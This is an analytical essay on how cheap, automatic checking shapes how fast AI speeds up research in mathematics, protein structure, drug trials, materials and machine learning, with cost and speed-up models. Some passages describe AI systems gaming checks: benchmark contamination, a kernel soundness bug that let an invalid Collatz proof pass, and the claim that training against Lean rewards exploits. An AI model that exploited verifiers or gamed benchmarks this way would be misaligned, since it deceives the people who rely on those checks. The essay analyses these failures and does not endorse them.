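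AI clearly helped with the first stage. Insilico made fewer than 80 molecules before picking one. The company estimates that this stage usually takes two and a half to four years, which would mean a saving of one to two and a half years, but nobody ran a conventional programme on the same target for comparison. Even if the design had taken no time, the other stages would still have taken almost four years in total.

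Biology sets only part of that time. Each patient in the phase 2a trial took the drug for only 12 weeks, so most of the 17 months went on finding patients, following them up and analysing the data. Better software might speed up some of this work, but not the 12 weeks of treatment.

The trial results came out in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was getting which treatment. The trial mainly tested safety. In the three drug groups, 72 to 83 per cent of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 per cent on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

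The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the 17 on the placebo. This is encouraging, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap: 11 to 186 millilitres for the highest dose and −116 to 76 for the placebo.

The trial's small size and the disease's slow progress both add to the uncertainty. In the trials that led to the approval of nintedanib, an existing treatment, patients on a placebo lost roughly 200 to 240 millilitres of lung capacity a year. That is about 50 millilitres in 12 weeks, less than the margin of error for a group of 18. Showing whether rentosertib slows the disease takes more patients and more time; the nintedanib trials followed 1,066 patients for a year. When the rentosertib results appeared, the drug still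 needed larger and longer trials before regulators could decide whether to approve it, and AI can do little to shorten a year of treatment.

### Protein structures: a check paid for in advance

In one biology problem, predicting the shape a protein folds into, AI developers could check their answers almost for free. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and for decades biologists could learn its folded shape only by measuring it, which often took months or years. Since 1971 they have deposited the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 structures by 2020. Its American operator has estimated that replacing a structure would cost around $100,000 on average, so the whole collection represents many billions of dollars of laboratory work.

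These measurements provided both training examples and a test. Since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have asked laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have recently measured but not yet published. Competitors receive only the amino acid sequence and submit a predicted shape. Competitors can't look up the answer, so the contest avoids much of the contamination that OpenAI found in SWE-bench.

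The main score compares the prediction with the measured structure at four levels of precision:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. A prediction with 60, 80, 95 and 100 per cent at the four distances scores about 84. A prediction that scores around 90 is roughly as accurate as an experiment. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92 overall and 87 on the hardest proteins.

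Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to its narrow, specialised source of data. Computation could move quickly because experimenters had already done the slow work of collecting that data. Most biological questions have no such archive. Drug developers, for example, have no collection of 170,000 drugs with measured effects on the same disease that they could use to score a new one.

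The contest also shows a system's accuracy only on proteins whose structures someone has measured, so it doesn't check any particular new prediction. AlphaFold estimates its confidence in each part of a new structure, but a biologist who needs to be sure still has to do an experiment. Even a correct shape isn't enough to know what the protein does in a cell, or whether a drug that fits it will be safe.

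Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports a campaign in which Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and a laboratory tested them. More than 20 per cent of the designs worked overall, but the rate ranged from 90 per cent for some targets to zero for others. The laboratory tests were needed to identify which designs to keep.

### An enzyme system with no known function

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery from the company's new biology laboratory. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes. The new system occurs in large viruses that infect bacteria. It also has repeats, which sit beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

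About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for enzymes of this type, and picked 20 that seemed worth studying further. Anthropic says an expert would need weeks or months for this, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the agents' transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats by reading the DNA directly. A conventional search program looks only for features specified in advance.

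The laboratory work has confirmed much less. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's scientists first examined data another team had published in 2022 on bacteria infected with one of these viruses, and found many small RNA molecules copied from the repeats. They then put the repeats into the bacterium *E. coli* and saw small RNAs again. So cells do copy this stretch of DNA into RNA. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the finding preliminary but told the UN Security Council that it "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism". The scientists have not yet shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs to make DNA, or that the system can edit a gene.

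### Who found it first?

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already found the same system. He says in elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that they identified and characterised these sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons". He classifies them as retrons, a known kind of system that makes DNA from an RNA template, and says they are nothing like CRISPR. But the group had not published the work, even as a preprint.

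Mestre had also used Claude heavily for his doctorate, and says it had access to his thesis drafts, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) says his team shared its research with the model. Mestre doesn't claim to have proof that Anthropic used that research. He thinks it more likely that the company's scientists brought prior knowledge to the search and directed it more than the word "autonomous" suggests. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic replied that it did not train the model on users' transcripts. Anthropic also acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims to have discovered only the pattern of repeats beside it.

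Outsiders can't settle this from the published material. Two groups searching the same kind of data for the same kind of enzyme may well find the same thing, and Amodei said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Anyone can look up the DNA to check that the repeats exist, without knowing how Claude found them. Credit is harder to assign, because biologists usually give it for published work, and Mestre's evidence was in private files. If his claim had been a finished proof, a dated Lean file would have established at least its date and correctness. No file could establish an enzyme's function, which has to be shown in the laboratory.

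### Vaults

Anthropic's next biology result involved more laboratory work. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) describes a search for relatives of the protein that forms vaults, hollow barrel-shaped particles found in animal cells. Claude searched a database of 15 billion proteins and found candidates in 29 large groups of bacteria and in viruses that infect them. Scientists then put candidate genes into *E. coli*. They were able to purify protein from fifteen of these, and by the company's account seven of those proteins assembled into vault-like particles. The team also measured the three-dimensional structure of one particle, which has 96 copies of the protein, compared with 78 in a human vault.

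Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, was not surprised by the search result, because earlier research had pointed to such proteins in bacteria and viruses. He thought the real advance was the experimental proof that the particles form. The work is a preprint that outside experts have not yet reviewed, and it doesn't explain what vaults are for. Biologists discovered vaults in 1986 and have since proposed about a dozen functions, but no one has confirmed any of them. Leonard Rome, who helped discover vaults, had joined the project as an adviser a month before. He told *Science* that the finding was very exciting, but that it was hard to say how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's enormous resources.

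## Comparing the cases: what cheap checking speeds up, and by how much

Here are the main cases side by side. Unless an entry says otherwise, the times cover checking alone, not finding the result.

| Case | What did the checking | Time taken | What it missed | What people still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | Twelve referees, then two proof assistants | Four years, then hours on a laptop plus 5,000 processor-hours | A translation done by hand | Rewrite the proof (20 work-years) |
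| AlphaProof, 2024 olympiad | Lean | Part of a search of up to three days | Pointless steps | Translate the problems, annotate the proofs |
| Gemini, 2025 olympiad | Human markers | Not published | How the company ran the system | Mark the proofs |
| Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems | An AI filter, then mathematicians | Not published | The filter passed 137 wrong answers and 50 to unintended questions | Grade answers, search the literature |
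| Unit distance conjecture | Outside mathematicians | Not published | No known error | Simplify and extend the proof |
| 68 Erdős problems in Lean | Lean and the comparator | No expert time on failures | Whether anyone can follow the proof | Choose problems, review statements, explain solutions |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Lean's kernel, nanoda | About six hours | Narrow definitions in the lemmas | Write a guide, rework code for Mathlib |
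| Collatz "disproof" | Lean's kernel, an old nanoda | Passed; three days until someone reported the kernel bug | That the proof was invalid | Find and fix the bug |
| First Proof, June | 30 experts | Two days for 39 solutions | Missing credit did not count | Everything |
| OpenAI's October release | Lean for 300 manuscripts | One day until three others were withdrawn | Whether the results matter | Referee about 420, decide what to read |
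| Navier–Stokes | Lean, run by OpenAI | Not published | Who had the idea | Settle the credit |
| Riemann hypothesis | Several independent checkers | About a day | Why the theorem is true | Explain and publish the proof |
| Bun's move to Rust | 60,624 tests | Part of an 11-day port, then over eight weeks as a preview | 19 regressions | Set the rules, fix what broke |
| AI-safety training methods | Several benchmarks | About 30 minutes per method, with training | Gains that didn't carry over from a single benchmark | Build the benchmarks |
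| Open-ended machine-learning papers | Authors of the original papers | Not published | Unclear with two papers | Judge everything |
| A-Lab | X-rays and automated refinement | 17 days, then over two years to correct the account | Disorder, earlier reports of the same compounds | Refine the patterns by hand |
| Protein structures | Measured shapes | Little per prediction, decades to build the archive | Proteins nobody has measured | Measure them |
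| Rentosertib | A trial with 71 patients | 17 months | Whether it slows the disease over a year | Run larger trials |

Automatic checking saves the most work where a machine can reject bad attempts without a person reading them. It also lets more people work on one proof. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, told the Simons Foundation that mathematicians' favorite thing about Lean is being able to work with people they have never met. Lean's kernel checks each contribution, so collaborators don't have to vet the person who wrote it. For the same reason, dozens of agents could work on the Fermat proof together.

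### What one correct result costs

Suppose an attempt costs g to generate and c to check, and has a chance s of being right. It takes 1/s attempts on average to get a right one, so

cost per accepted result = (g + c) / s

This assumes that the check makes no mistakes. The numbers below are invented:

| | g | c | s | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model, expert referees | $200 | $4,000 | 2% | $210,000 |
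| Unreliable model, kernel | $200 | $1 | 2% | $10,050 |
| Reliable model, expert referees | $200 | $4,000 | 80% | $5,250 |
| Reliable model, kernel | $200 | $1 | 80% | $251 |

Cheap checking and reliable generation can partly replace each other, since either one alone cuts the cost by a factor of 20 or more. A model with expert referees would match the $10,050 once it was right about 42 per cent of the time. The kernel saves about $200,000 per result when the model is right 2 per cent of the time, but only $5,000 when it is right 80 per cent. This fits the evidence that a kernel matters less for olympiad problems than for open ones. Epoch AI made 172 attempts on Erdős conjectures that its models never solved. If each attempt had produced a plausible proof, referees working at the pace of First Proof's June test would have spent about 260 expert-days rejecting them.

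The $1 leaves out the work of writing the proof in Lean, which was prohibitive for years even though running Lean's kernel was cheap. Floris van Doorn says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising a one-page textbook proof took several days or even weeks with all the definitions already in place. Peter Scholze waited half a year to learn that his proof was correct. If writing in Lean tripled the cost of an attempt to $600, an accepted result from the unreliable model would cost $30,050, still a seventh of the cost with referees.

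Someone also has to read the formal statement, but only once for each accepted result. Call this cost r:

cost per accepted result = (g + c) / s + r

If r is $4,000, as much as a referee's fee, the total is $14,050. The human share falls from $200,000 to $4,000 because the expert reads one result instead of 50. Sometimes the expert has to repeat the reading. Shum compares every Lean statement in his textbook project with the original, and treats the comparison as out of date if either changes.

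Outside mathematics, the check often makes mistakes. Suppose it passes 5 per cent of wrong attempts, and each one that passes later costs $10,000 to fix. At a 2 per cent success rate there are 49 wrong attempts for every right one, and about 2.5 of them pass. Fixing them adds about $24,500 to the original $10,050, so most of the cost now comes from the check's mistakes.

### How much faster research can get

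The steps that AI doesn't speed up set a limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If those steps take a share h of the time, and everything else gets k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose choosing questions and understanding and explaining results take 30 per cent of research time. Research would then go 2.7 times faster if everything else were sped up tenfold, and 3.3 times faster if everything else took no time. Nobody has measured this share, and it surely varies between problems.

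If choosing questions takes 10 per cent of the time and digestion takes 20, no longer requiring digestion raises the maximum speed-up to ten times. People who use the fast primality test that depends on the generalised Riemann hypothesis already work this way. In Proofs and Prompts' *Mathematics* (2026), Tiago Veríssimo, a doctoral student at Newcastle University, expects a bigger change. He thinks AI will learn to explain proofs, build theories and acquire a "taste" for interesting questions. If it also does these things much faster than people, the 30 per cent spent on choosing questions and digestion shrinks too, and the formula sets no fixed limit.

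Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, largely agrees with Collas that the real product of mathematics is understanding. On that view, dropping digestion would produce more theorems but not more mathematics. Bessis also suggests why digestion could slow down. He once announced his best theorem in a remark on a slide, hoping that someone younger would write it up. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's incentive to do so. Hundreds of correct but unexplained AI proofs could have the same effect.

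This probably won't happen to famous results. Леви reports in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Математика с ИИ ускорилась*) that another Anthropic researcher, Luke Sernau, cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to 300,000, and that mathematicians have started a project on Terence Tao's blog to turn it into readable text. But the rest of the field may have to wait. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says experts can barely keep up with the new results, according to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, which adds that fully understanding the proofs could take years.

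Proofs can also wait in a queue to be checked. Леви, citing the site MLQ.ai, says that by 30 November the Lean community had confirmed only one of at least 12 claimed proofs. People have to agree on the formal statement and organise the independent checks, and a proof published only in prose needs formalising first.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei argued that the ease of training AI to do a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is". He expects AI to solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". By verifiable he means that people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check correlates closely with the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse.

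Lean's kernel meets most of these conditions, at least for correctness. Checking the whole Fermat proof takes hours, but the agents checked it in small pieces. The kernel only passes or fails a proof, but Wei points out that averaging over many attempts gives a graded score. AlphaProof got a graded score by subtracting a point for every step.

The law also fits the slow cases. Wei's example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but takes years to test. He adds that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key. Biologists did this when they measured 170,000 protein structures.

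But easy checking can't be the whole explanation. Mathematicians had proof-checking kernels long before AI could write research proofs, so better models mattered too. All 68 problems in Epoch's Erdős benchmark had the same kind of check, yet GPT-6 Astra solved only two within the rules. The words "possible to solve" also make the law hard to refute, because one can always say that an unsolved problem was too hard. Wei makes a riskier prediction, that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved "in the next few years".

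The success of models that write proofs in prose is harder to explain with the law, because nobody could check their new proofs mechanically. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* suggests an explanation by distinguishing a problem that can itself be checked from a set of related problems that can be checked with extra information, such as an answer key. A model can practise on olympiad problems with known answers and then write a proof that only an expert can judge. Training would then depend on how easily people can check the practice problems and how similar these are to the real task. This makes the law more plausible but much harder to apply, because nobody knows in advance how well a skill will transfer.

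### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They argue that as computing power and data make work cheaper to automate, the scarce input becomes the human time needed to verify it. They write the cost of verifying a task as

c = w × t / S

Here w is what the expert's time is worth, t is how long it takes for the truth to become known, and S is the expert's experience. With w = 100, t = 10 and S = 1, the cost is 1,000. An expert with twice the experience who charges three times as much would cost 1,500, despite needing less time. Catalini and colleagues also include the delay because whoever vouches for the work is responsible for any error until someone finds it.

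They predict trouble where a task is cheap to automate but expensive to verify, because firms will be tempted to use unchecked output. The software company that cut back on human review may be an example, although its developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards.

Part of the conclusion follows from how Catalini and colleagues define their terms. They count a check as execution instead of verification once it becomes a routine measurement, like a unit test. Lean's kernel therefore counts as execution, and verification means whatever people still have to judge. On these definitions, automating a check can only move the bottleneck to the remaining judgements. The substantive question is how much those judgements hold back everything else.

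Their production formula is surprisingly optimistic about this. It combines measurable work M, which machines can do, with human judgement N:

effective labour = N^(1−α) × M^α

If α is ½, a hundredfold increase in M raises effective labour tenfold, and further increases keep raising it without limit. In Demirer, Musolff and Yang's model of software development, the gain is at most 26 per cent when the inputs count equally, however much code AI writes. The two models differ mainly in how well machine work can substitute for human work, and only Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated this from data. Nobody has estimated it for mathematics, where an estimate would require counting understood results as well as proved ones.

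Catalini and colleagues also worry that AI is taking over the routine tasks through which experts learn to judge work. If AI proves every lemma, fewer students may learn enough to notice a wrong definition. Mathematics has some protection because students can practise on theorems already proved, but they also need jobs to make the practice worthwhile.

### Feedback loops

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI that improves AI research could set off an acceleration that continues without more researchers or computing power. They think a narrow acceleration is plausible in work that is easy to verify, such as optimising algorithms, programming and much of mathematics, while other work lags behind.

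In their model, this happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1. The first is the return on research effort, which they put at about 1. The second is how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5. The third is how much more productive AI researchers become with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Given the first two estimates, the third has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent a point.

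Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point raises productivity by 9 per cent. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude gained 16 points between early 2025 and Opus 4.8; 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain per point may be lower, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold.

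Even an acceleration that starts may stop when it reaches work that AI can't speed up. Suppose a model needs two kinds of algorithm, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If A₁ and A₂ are both 2, A is 1. If agents make A₂ ten times better, A rises to about 1.8, and no further improvement in A₂ can bring it above 2.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making finished models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. OpenAI's November figures don't fit this view well, because its agents did worst at writing code to run finished models. But these figures are success rates, which don't measure how much time AI saves.

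### Other reasons mathematics might have gone first

Mathematics also has a huge written record. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, points out that people gave the AI systems the problems and the history of work on them. This clearly helped, since the unit distance proof used a theorem from the 1960s and three systems in First Proof's June test translated a published proof. But medicine and machine learning have large literatures too, so a written record isn't enough on its own.

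Another explanation is that mathematics needs no laboratory. This overlaps with cheap checking, because AI can also propose crystals and drugs without a laboratory, but testing whether they work requires one.

Two experiments in machine learning, a field with plenty of text and no need for a wet lab, help separate these explanations. Both used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents outdid people's ideas when they had benchmarks to improve, but not when they had an open question and no score, as we would expect if checking matters most. However, the open questions were also broader and took days instead of hours, so difficulty may explain part of the difference.

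Money and attention are harder to rule out. OpenAI reportedly spent $15 million on the Navier–Stokes problem, and few fields get that much for a single question. Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* reports that doubleAI, a start-up co-founded by Amnon Shashua, has raised more than $220 million. Shashua announced that the company had solved a 38-year-old problem in graph theory, and a few days later it launched its first product, a model that makes code for graphics processors more efficient. Mathematics may attract this money partly because an outsider who distrusts a company can still verify its theorem. If so, easy checking speeds up a field partly by attracting money. But drug development also attracts a great deal of money and its trials still take years, which counts against a purely financial explanation.

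### Predictions for other fields

Four properties of a check should affect how quickly a field automates:

| Field | Cost | Completeness | Delay | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Low once the proof is in Lean | Full for validity, none for importance | Minutes to hours | High, apart from soundness bugs and wrong statements |
| Software | Low | Partial | Minutes, but some faults take months to appear | Low |
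| Machine-learning research | Moderate | Partial | Hours, longer for large models | Low |
| Materials | High | Partial | Days | Moderate, because software can misread a pattern |
| Medicines | Very high | Partial | Years | High in blinded, randomised trials |

In software, completeness will probably matter most. Where people already agree on a specification, as in compression and cryptography, teams will probably ship more code with proofs. Elsewhere, the volume of code will probably keep growing faster than the amount of software people use. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) argues that the demanding work for people is deciding whether "I wrote down the right thing", but adds that specifications are also easier to try out and revise when proofs take little effort. The prediction fails if releases and use catch up with the volume of code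 while teams keep the same tests and reviewers, or if teams with a settled specification still find proofs too slow in a few years.

Machine-learning research has checks that are quick but easy to game, so agents' scores should rise faster on benchmarks they can see than on hidden ones. Agents should also contribute more to tuning than to new ideas. If scores on hidden benchmarks improve just as much after several rounds of optimisation, gaming matters less than the table suggests. If expert reviewers who don't know who wrote the papers accept agents' work on open questions as often as people's, agents don't need a score to do that kind of research.

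Delay also limits how fast improvements build on each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay before an improvement in AI raises research productivity. In an invented example where each round of improvement raises productivity by 10 per cent, productivity would grow 3.1-fold in a year if rounds took a month, but only 1.1-fold if they took a year. Large training runs should therefore slow this feedback even if small experiments become almost free. This prediction would be wrong if progress sped up sharply while the time from an idea to a finished model stayed the same.

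Predicted materials should keep outnumbering confirmed ones, and the number confirmed should depend mainly on how many samples laboratories can make and measure. If laboratories confirmed far more useful and genuinely new compounds without adding equipment or staff, that would be evidence against this forecast.

In medicine the checks are slow and expensive, so designing drugs faster should help only a little. If rentosertib's design stage had taken no time, its development up to the first patient results would have been only 1.4 times faster, and the larger trials still to come will lower that figure. Better predictions of which drugs will work could help much more. If, for illustration, trials of one drug cost $100 million and one drug in ten succeeds, each success costs $1 billion, and raising the success rate to one in five would halve that. AI's largest effect on medicine may therefore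 be fewer failed trials. The prediction about speed would be wrong if AI-designed drugs reached approval in half the usual time without shorter trials or looser rules.

Some claims in physics can be checked by calculation, as in mathematics, while others need experiments, as in medicine. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped to train AI models, argues that AI could propose a better theory of quantum gravity but not establish it, because experiments have yet to favour any existing candidate. If so, AI should produce many more consistent theories without settling which one describes the universe. This prediction would be wrong if physicists agreed on one theory without new observations.

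In mathematics, soundness bugs should keep turning up in kernels that nobody has proved correct, because training against Lean also rewards exploits. A year of heavy training and deliberate searching without a new bug would suggest that Lean is harder to game than it looked in the summer of 2026.
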